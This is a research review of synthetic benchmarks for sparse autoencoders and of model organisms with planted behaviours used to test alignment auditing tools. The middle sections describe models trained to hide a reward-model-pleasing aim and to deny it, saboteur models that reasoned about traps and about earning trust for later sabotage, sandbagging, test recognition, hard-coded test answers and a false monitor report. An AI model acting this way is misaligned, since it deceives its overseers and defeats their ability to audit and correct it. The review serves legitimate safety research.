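Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest more generally that flexible methods of choosing active directions overfit easily, which might explain why simple SAEs are so hard to beat. Later results make this doubtful. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the overlap experiment with slightly different settings, including child features whose strength did not depend on their parents. The table shows the average MCC over three training runs.

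| Design | 256 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 1,536 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Matryoshka | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| BatchTopK | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Standard | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Matching Pursuit was the best of these five designs at the heaviest overlap, where it should have overfitted most. Matryoshka beat it at only two of the six sizes tested, 768 (the benchmark's standard setting) and 1,024. Matching Pursuit may still use irrelevant features to improve its reconstruction, but the ranking depends on a setting that the benchmark's designers had to guess.

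Vafaii and colleagues also introduced a more flexible design, BeFOND, which revises its estimate of every feature's presence over many steps, with overlapping features suppressing each other. For example, either rain or a sprinkler could explain a wet lawn. Without clear evidence from the roof, each cause has a probability of 0.29. If the roof is also wet, the probability of rain rises to 0.96 and that of the sprinkler drops to 0.03, even though the lawn is just as wet as before. They proved that an SAE that computes each feature's strength from one fixed reading of the input generally can't reproduce such probabilities exactly.

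BeFOND's MCC stayed between 0.80 and 0.81 from 384 to 1,536 dimensions. In a separate test with 256 dimensions, its MCC was 0.69 with the suppression. Without any interaction between features, it was 0.28, hardly better than random directions would score in so few dimensions. Flexibility is therefore not the problem in itself. However, BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

### Five effects that were already known

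The case for the benchmark's realism rests on five effects that researchers had already seen in SAEs trained on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs score well on other measures despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on those measures.
- SAEs do worse than supervised probes.
- Using more directions per input raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

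Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim too much when they say this shows that performance on the benchmark transfers to SAEs trained on language models. They knew the effects when they designed the world, and they probably wouldn't have chosen a world that failed to reproduce them. Some of the effects would also appear almost anywhere. A detector that responds more often will usually catch more true cases and raise more false alarms, and a probe trained with labels should beat a tool trained without them.

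The two reconstruction effects are better evidence because they are more specific. They also held when the correlations, the feature frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy changed, so they don't seem to depend on careful tuning of those settings. The overlap results of Vafaii and colleagues are the main exception.

A correct prediction would be more convincing than another match with a known result. BeFOND's results come closer to a correct prediction, since it led on both the synthetic data and activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 directions, it scored 0.827 on a test of editing one attribute of an entity without changing others, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. But BeFOND is only one design, and both results come from the same paper.

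### The lower-bound argument

*SynthSAEBench* also argues that an SAE design that fails on its synthetic data is unlikely to work on a language model. SAEs assume that features are linear directions, which is true in the synthetic data but may not be true in a language model. This argument depends less on the synthetic data being realistic.

Nonlinear features can't explain these results, but this world may still be harder than a language model in other ways. By the benchmark's own estimate, its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Even ten trillion random directions would overlap less in a model with 6,000 dimensions or more, so an SAE that fails here because of overlap might do better in a larger model. On the other hand, related features in a real model may have similar directions, whereas in this world "dog" and "golden retriever"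 are no closer than any other pair.

The number of learned directions also complicates the argument. The SAEs have 4,096 directions for 16,384 features because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models never have enough. An SAE could still get a perfect score by learning 4,096 features exactly and ignoring the rest, but training doesn't reward it for doing so.

The problem is easy to calculate for an SAE with one learned direction and two perpendicular features. If the first feature is always active with strength 1 and the second is active with the same strength half the time, a direction that matches the first exactly leaves an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting the direction 32° towards the second feature reduces the error to 0.19, but also reduces its similarity to the first feature to 0.85. Training the SAE to minimize error therefore prevents it from reaching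 a perfect MCC.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this mixing of features as the problem that better designs should solve, which is reasonable if SAEs for language models also have too few directions. But a low score could mean either that a design is bad at separating features or that it responds correctly to having too few directions. Vafaii and colleagues also tested the same design with 16,384 directions, which helps distinguish between these explanations.

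### Testing the metrics

Researchers judge SAEs for language models by indirect metrics, most of them from a collection called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin used the synthetic world to check those metrics. He tested whether better SAEs got better scores, using 35 SAEs of known quality, seven for each of the five designs.

Three of the metrics can work on synthetic activations. Sparse probing measures how well a concept can be detected from a few of the SAE's directions. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) starts with probes for several related concepts, such as four professions. It switches off the N directions that most affect one probe and measures how much more that probe's accuracy drops than the others'. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, in which, for instance, every doctor is a man. It switches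 off the N directions most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin also measured each metric's noise by running it five times with different random seeds on the same Gemma-2-2B SAE. The table shows these results alongside the rank correlations from the synthetic SAEs, where +1 means the metric and the true MCC rank the SAEs identically. The third column shows how far apart the scores from two single runs must be for the difference to be reliable.

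| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 direction | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 |

At its standard setting of N = 10, TPP had no relationship with MCC, and the smallest difference it could reliably detect was larger than the score itself. It tracked quality better on features that the SAEs had little room to learn (+0.42), where a good metric should show no relationship. SCR performed reasonably at N = 10 but tended to give worse SAEs higher scores at N = 500. At least at large N, both metrics also fell as SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained for longer, as if training made the SAEs worse.

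Sparse probing did best, but its scores saturate. With 16 directions, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCCs differed widely.

#### A perfect SAE and three broken ones

A synthetic world can provide a perfect SAE as a control, which no language model can. Chanin built this oracle from 4,096 true directions and their exact strengths, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. The oracle still ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at its standard setting, possibly because it uses only one direction for a single feature, so SCR also switches off nine others that should stay on.

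He added three broken SAEs at the other end of the scale. Two had random weights, and in one of these he adjusted the threshold so that the usual number of directions was active. The third was a trained SAE with its output directions shuffled, so that it detected features at the right times but added the wrong direction for each. Broken SAEs don't require known features, so Chanin could also make two of them from a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B and run all six SAEBench metrics on them:

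| Metric | Intact SAE | Directions shuffled | Random weights, matched activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL (editing one attribute) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

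The first three metrics can't detect the shuffling, because they depend only on when directions are active. SCR, which did badly elsewhere, detects it easily. TPP's drop is less clear, since its score for the intact SAE varied by 0.029 between runs. Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP and reporting the other four by default. Of those four, only RAVEL detects the shuffling, so someone who left it out could publish an SAE whose directions were all wrong.

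#### How far the audit can be trusted

Some of the audit's evidence is weaker than its conclusions suggest. To test whether SCR's correlation depended on the world's settings, Chanin changed the feature frequencies and strengths and trained five new SAEs in each version. The correlation was +0.90 in one version and −0.10 in another, which he takes as evidence that SCR is fragile. But five SAEs can be ordered in 120 ways, and 5 of those orderings give a correlation of at least +0.90, so chance could explain part of the difference. The negative correlation at N = 500 is much stronger evidence because it comes from all 35 SAEs.

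Chanin is also the first author of *SynthSAEBench*, and the two papers depend on each other. *SynthSAEBench* uses results from SAEBench as evidence that its synthetic world is realistic, and the other paper uses that world to judge SAEBench. The argument isn't fully circular, because the noise and the falling scores come from SAEs trained on a real language model. Chanin also co-authored the BeFOND paper, so a test by another group in a differently built world would be valuable.

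The audit's most practical finding comes from a real language model rather than the synthetic world. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and four of those seven measure only reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant came out best in each round of training. A small improvement on one of these benchmarks in a single training run is therefore weak evidence that a new design is better.

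Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin couldn't compare them with the ground truth in a world made of random vectors. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses a real network and pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. The network's true features remain unknown, but the change in the input is known exactly, so the SAE directions matched to "striped belly" should activate when the stripes appear.

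They also let several directions represent one attribute, since an SAE might have one direction for stripes and another for bellies. MCC would give such a split a lower score. Of the metrics they compared, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. SAEs with more directions matched the attributes better but tended to respond less accurately when an attribute changed.

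### Features that are not straight lines

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, their overlap, their correlations and the shape of the hierarchy, because nobody knows these for a language model. Their largest assumption is that every feature is a single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues had already found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A position on a circle takes two numbers, so a single direction can't represent it.

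In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic world for such cases. It contains 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips. Each activation is the sum of one point from each of a few shapes, plus noise. They trained SAEs with 512 directions and varied how many could be active at once.

An SAE can represent a circle, such as one formed by the days of the week, compactly with a few directions that together span its plane. It can also cover the circle in patches, with one direction for the beginning of the week and another for the weekend. When very few directions could be active, the SAEs split the shapes among unrelated groups of directions. They did best with about four active directions, where a small group often covered a whole shape. With more, many redundant directions responded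 to each point and no small group described the shape.

The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B resembled this last case. They needed far more directions to reconstruct a shape than the shape had dimensions. Among the directions that represented calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Someone who examined these directions one at a time could describe each correctly and still miss that the model places years along a continuous curve.

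In the synthetic world, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which directions make each other more or less likely to be active, and the resulting groups matched the known shapes. The same method recovered known structures in Llama, including temperature and colour, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text. Nobody can check this new structure against a list of true features. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround because many directions respond to several things.

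These results also limit what we can conclude from *SynthSAEBench*. *SynthSAEBench* argues that since SAEs fail even when features are linear, the fault lies in the SAEs and not in the assumption of linearity. Its results do show a fault in the SAEs, but they don't rule out a problem with the assumption, because an SAE trained on a language model could suffer from both.

Adding curved features to the benchmark would require a different score. Suppose a circle lies in the plane of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE learns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). These span the same plane, so the SAE has recovered the correct plane, but its MCC is only 0.71. The generator determines the circle but not which two axes should describe it, so the score has to compare planes instead of single directions.

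## Models with planted behaviours for testing alignment tools

To test an alignment tool, a designer plants a known habit or aim in a language model and asks someone who doesn't know what it is to identify it. The ground truth is a sentence describing that habit or aim, such as "this model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy". Designers use this test because even a perfect list of a model's features would not show how the model will behave.

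An earlier form of the method used small reinforcement-learning worlds, in which a program learns from rewards. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind had an agent move around a grid and collect rewards, while a separate, hidden score measured what the designers really wanted. In one of these worlds, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut but is only sometimes present. The hidden score penalises the shortcut either way, so it exposes an agent that behaves well only under supervision. These worlds test the learner, whereas a designer who plants a behaviour already knows what the learner should do and is testing the auditor.

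### An aim hidden from four teams

The best-known example is the model that Marks and colleagues built for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Many language models learn from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers in place of a human judge. Marks and colleagues wanted a model whose hidden aim was to please reward models, even where the scores are mistaken. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the aim was planted in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5:

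1. The model read synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor.
2. Demonstrations and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

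The five remaining preferences were used to test whether the model had learned 47 separate habits or a general aim of pleasing reward models. The model had read about these five but had not been trained to act on them. Of the two explanations, only the general aim would explain why it acted on them anyway.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The game can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because there were only four teams and the three that succeeded had both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that success depended crucially on the data.

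Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same aim in Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The better answer was the one that indulged more of the preferences. DPO also increased the five held-out behaviours, so training on the documents can't fully explain them. Training the model only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way.

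At this stage the model still confessed under questioning, so they trained it to stop. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Two techniques that had worked on the original model also failed on this one. The first, having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, had revealed something about the original model's preferences in 1.2% of samples. The second, having the model continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour, had worked in 11.4%. The cause is unclear because the two models differ in size, maker and training, but a tool's score on one model is evidently a poor guide to its score on another with the same planted aim.

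### Agents as repeatable auditors

A human team can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents that chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the aim of Marks and colleagues' model in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Bricken and colleagues had developed the agent on this game, so the success rates might be lower on a new one.

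The agents could also succeed with an SAE, but only if its training data included the invented Oxford documents. Such an SAE may be an indirect way of searching the training data. A developer who doesn't know which data caused a problem, or whether any specific data did, needs a tool that works without being trained on that data.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) partly for this purpose. An NLA replaces an SAE's list of directions with ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to minimise

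error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

so a description earns a high score if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. Nothing in this formula requires the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point.

They then gave NLAs to an agent auditing Marks and colleagues' model. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports that agents without the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's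 descriptions of the reply, which labelled the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that had all the training data, but they did not help agents that had only the pretraining data, which includes the Oxford documents. The pretraining-only agents searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, which mostly searched the later stages of training because they expected the problem to be there. SAEs trained on generic data didn't reliably help in any condition.

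The result is a real advance over tools that need the incriminating data, but three choices made the test easier than an audit of an unknown model:

- The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the underlying idea.
- The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it may have known about the Oxford study from its own weights. A useful control would be to give it activations from a normal model and count how often it mentions reward models anyway.
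- They had extended an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from a model's internals, after finding that it undervalued such reports. The change is reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence an NLA provides. It is also one reason not to compare the 12–15% with Bricken and colleagues' 13%, which came from a different agent as well.

NLAs also make things up, such as quotations and names, though these usually fit the topic of the text. Removing a true claim from a description tends to hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking single claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the same weakness with a surrogate model. The true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent accounts containing one to four false claims in only 56–64%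 of cases. Training rewards text that identifies the activation, and a mostly correct text can do that well even if it contains a false claim.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built audit tasks such as catching a fabrication that the model doesn't mention. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) improved on every task early in training, but got worse on some as training continued.

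### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single planted aim can't show whether it works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as giving only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, or hard-coding answers to pass the tests for an impossible coding problem.

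The models learned each behaviour in one of two ways. Half trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half trained on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. All the models were then trained not to confess to the behaviour, again in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing, while KTO also gives it confessions as examples of what to avoid. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession, there are 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

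The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was correct. The table shows the auditor's average success rate.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
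| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without the helper, the same three methods were no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

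Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can produce the right evidence without improving the investigation. One cause is that agents neglect the tool, and another is that its output distracts them. Agents that had read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. Agents also failed to interpret good evidence. On a model that hard-coded test answers, an SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

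Tools that read or change activations helped on some models. On models planted with documents and given the SFT training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models planted with demonstrations and given the same training, and they lowered success by nearly four points on the KTO models. SAEs helped most clearly on a model sceptical of AI regulation, which the agent identified in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and in 1 of 16 without. However, the researchers had used that model and 11 others to develop the tools. All 12 had the SFT training, so some of the tools' advantage on SFT models may come from tuning the tools on these 12.

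The gap also depends on the agent. A stronger agent might use text completion without prompting, so these results rank combinations of a tool, its presentation and an agent. This ranking helps a developer choose an auditing system, but it is less useful to someone improving a tool, who should also test the tool's output directly.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A planted behaviour can be too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, took 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned on a single theme. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of random web text and calculated, for each of the first five positions j,

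δⱼ = average of (fine-tuned activation at j − original activation at j)

The difference, δ, revealed the theme even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, decoding δ into words gave "culinary", and adding δ to the model's activations made it answer unrelated requests with recipe-like text.

An agent with these results and five questions identified at least the broad theme for 91% of the models, and an agent with the results but no questions did so for 82%. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

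Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the activation that lies along δ with its value from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data worsened in all three models. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as expected if the constant signal is useless there. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, they worsened slightly, but replacing other directions in that model also made predictions worse.

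Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens these traces, because a bias towards cakes then no longer always helps the model predict the text. Even one ordinary document for every ten on the theme weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent scored above 2 out of 5 on average. In Llama 3.2 1B, though, mixing also weakened the false beliefs that the researchers were trying to plant, which accounts for part of the improvement. Chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. A tool that succeeds by finding δ may therefore do well on models with planted behaviours but fail to detect a behaviour acquired in normal training.

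### The same habit, planted seven ways

A model that shows its habit more often is easier to detect, so a fair comparison of planting methods has to keep the strength of the habit constant. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did this for three harmless habits: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each habit using demonstrations, documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO), with and without unrelated data. A seventh method altered part of the data from the model's original preference training and repeated that stage, to imitate a model that had picked up the habit naturally. With few exceptions, the share of relevant prompts on which a model showed its habit stayed within six percentage points across methods.

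Tool scores still varied widely. No training method made habits consistently easy or hard to detect across habits, tools and base models, though the seventh method often produced models that were harder to read. Students trained on another model's conversations were usually much harder to read still. A model can be hard to read for reasons unrelated to how real habits arise, so this doesn't make the students more realistic. The seventh method is arguably more realistic because it resembles ordinary training.

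Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models trained to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The models had learned to answer with one word and could no longer explain a decision. Their general chat scores had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and the naturalness of their written reasoning to 46.7%. Retraining with DPO repaired much of this damage.

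Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, those that had kept more general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, which translates activations directly into likely words (a rank correlation of 0.76). The planting methods affected both measures, which may partly explain the correlation. Still, when a tool fails on a damaged model, the cause may be the damage rather than a flaw in the tool.

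Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over imitation, followed by averaging the weights with those of the original model:

final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights

A q of 1 keeps the full habit and all the damage, and a q of 0 removes both, so the designer looks for a value in between that keeps enough of the habit. They also advise against adding chat data indiscriminately, because some models trained on such mixtures lost chat quality. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' advice to mix in as much unrelated data as possible, but both can be right, because Minder and colleagues are concerned with traces rather than damage. A designer who mixes in data should measure both damage and traces.

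| Way of planting | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Easiest to audit in AuditBench; can leave strong traces |
| Demonstrations | Harder to audit in AuditBench; may not generalise beyond the trained behaviours |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | Generalised to held-out behaviours in the Llama replication; tends to stay closer to the original model |
| Reinforcement learning | Part of Marks and colleagues' recipe, but not compared separately |
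| Altering the original training data | Often harder to read than training added afterwards |
| Imitating another planted model | Usually much harder to read |

In AuditBench, average success across tools was 51.3% for document-trained models with SFT training against confession, and 22.2% for demonstration-trained models with KTO. These two groups differ both in how the behaviour was planted and in how the models were trained not to confess it. The demonstrations were also mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations, while AuditBench describes no such mixture for the documents, so the document-trained models may seem easier to audit partly because their training data was narrower. For reinforcement learning, the most useful missing experiment would plant the same habit by reward in one model and by imitation in another, match its strength across the two, and run the same tools on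 both.

### What the model actually learned

Like a network that learns a shortcut instead of a grammar's rule, a planted model may have learned something other than what its designer intended. Wang and colleagues planted a bias towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. A model that gives this diagnosis to every patient would pass a test on female patients, and a tool that reported "over-diagnoses arthritis" would be right about the model but wrong by the answer key. They therefore compare two rates:

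- how often the model gives the biased answer when the patient is a woman
- how often it gives that answer when the same case doesn't mention a woman

Only a high first rate and a low second one show that the intended trigger matters.

The base model's own quirks are a further problem. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's before building AuditBench, so an agent can find a real fault and still fail the test because the fault wasn't planted. It helps to have a matched control model, trained in the same way but without the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used five such pairs, with behaviours such as laziness and avoiding shutdown, and trained a small share of each model's parameters on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behaviour in narrow situations was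 faster than its control at learning to show it everywhere. The method needs examples of the behaviour, so it can only confirm behaviours that investigators already suspect.

### When is it deception?

Scoring whether a model deceives its user is harder than scoring whether it adds chocolate to recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model wrote the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Someone scoring the NLA as a lie detector would have to decide whether this was a hit or a false alarm, given that the user got the right answer.

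The label "benign" can mislead, because a model that nobody trained to sabotage may still misbehave. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and asked an auditor to tell them from two benign versions. The auditor, a researcher working with an automated agent, identified all five correctly. He was more than 97% sure of each saboteur, but he put the chance that a benign model was a saboteur at up to 50%, because the benign models also misbehaved. One had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor.

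Working alone, the automated agent flagged only one saboteur. It had usually marked the damning transcripts correctly, but they got lost among about 2,100 others in its overall summary. Averages can easily hide such cases. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts scored 10 instead of 1, the average would rise by less than 0.1. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

One fix is to define the label as the result of an experiment. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes writing each question about a model as a program and taking the program's output as the truth. The example program for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, gives the model a set of tasks with and without a notice that this is a safety evaluation. It reports sandbagging if the average quality falls by more than 1.5 points out of 10 when the notice is present.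 No one has to plant a behaviour, and two researchers who run the program should get nearly the same answer. But the quality might also fall because the notice confuses the model, so researchers still need other evidence that the model is underperforming deliberately.

### Models that recognise a test

Like the gridworld agent that behaved well only under supervision, a language model can behave well because it detects a test. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models received an unauthorised order to deploy an AI model. Before refusing, the saboteur wrote out reasoning about whether the situation was a trap and how refusing might build trust and allow more sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

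Models don't always write down their suspicion that they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for such thoughts in Claude Opus 4.6, checking 50 random points in each response. According to Anthropic, the NLA descriptions showed signs of test recognition on 26% of problems in a common coding benchmark and in 16% of a set of tests for destructive actions, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The model never mentioned any suspicion in the destructive-action tests.

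The researchers didn't know what the model believed, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a model that merely registered artificial wording or benchmark formatting would produce the same NLA results. The measure flagged only two of 50 real coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. This supports the objection, because it shows that the measure can respond to the topic of testing when the model isn't being tested. The results are good evidence that Claude represents some difference between tests and real use,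 but weaker evidence that it believes it is being tested. A better control would use real requests that look artificial, such as an exam question that a student pastes in.

Whichever explanation is right, making tests more realistic should help. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. Its transcripts were then judged more realistic than genuine ones 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The audited models cheated about as often as before, so artificial prompts had probably not kept the models from cheating much more in these audits, unless the models could still easily recognise the improved prompts as tests.

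Planted models can help with this confound too. Hua and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, trained a model to behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. With such a model, the designer can choose the cue that signals a test, add or remove it without changing the rest of the prompt, and check whether a tool responds to the cue or to artificial wording in general.

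## Which findings carry over to natural data

In Vafaii and colleagues' synthetic activations with 768 dimensions, Matryoshka SAEs had an MCC of 0.76 and standard SAEs had 0.60. A reader could take an effect (heavier overlap between features makes them harder to recover), a ranking (Matryoshka SAEs beat standard ones) or a number (the MCC of 0.76) from these experiments.

Any of these findings could fail to hold for a language model while the others hold. The ranking and the number changed even within the synthetic world. When the same features had to fit into 256 dimensions, the scores of all five established designs fell, as expected from the effect, but the standard design beat Matryoshka, whose score fell by a third.

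To show that an effect carries over, a researcher has to make the same change in natural data, with a control, and see the result move in the same direction. To show that a ranking carries over, the researcher has to compare several tools on several natural models, using a trustworthy measure of quality. If luck alone decided the scores of five tools, the synthetic winner would also win on a natural model one time in five, so a shared winner is weak evidence. The full order would match only one time in 120. Numbers are the hardest to check, because the researcher has to know the true value in at least some natural cases. They also change easily. For example, Jumelet and Zuidema found a gap between perplexities on generated and real book sentences.

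### Syllable statistics in real Italian

Psychologists have spent longer than machine-learning researchers studying whether findings from artificial data carry over to natural data. In Saffran, Aslin and Newport's study, infants heard synthesised speech in which only syllable statistics marked the words. Their ability to find words from these statistics matters outside the laboratory only if natural speech contains the same cue and infants can pick it up among many others.

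Swingley (2005) analysed syllable statistics in Dutch and English speech to infants and concluded that they could help infants locate words. In *Testing the limits of statistical learning for word segmentation*, Johnson and Tyler (2010) object that such analyses use transcripts. Fluent speech blurs many of the regularities that a transcript preserves, and infants of six to eight months have not yet learned all of their language's consonants.

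In *Statistical Learning in a Natural Language by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Pelucchi, Hay and Saffran (2009) played fluent Italian to 72 infants from English-speaking homes. The speech was natural, but the researchers had chosen its words so that the syllables of *fuga* and *melo* occurred nowhere else, which made the transitional probability inside these words 1.0. In *casa* and *bici* it was 0.33, because *ca*, for example, also occurred in words such as *capita* and *cadi*. The infants could tell the two kinds of word apart. *Statistical Learning Across Development*, a review, points out that both kinds had occurred equally often, so the infants could not have relied on the frequency of whole words.

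The infants could still have relied on syllable frequency. Transitional probability is a pair's count divided by the count of its first syllable, so two equally common words can differ in it only if their first syllables differ in frequency. An infant who had grown tired of hearing *ca* would also listen longer to *fuga*.

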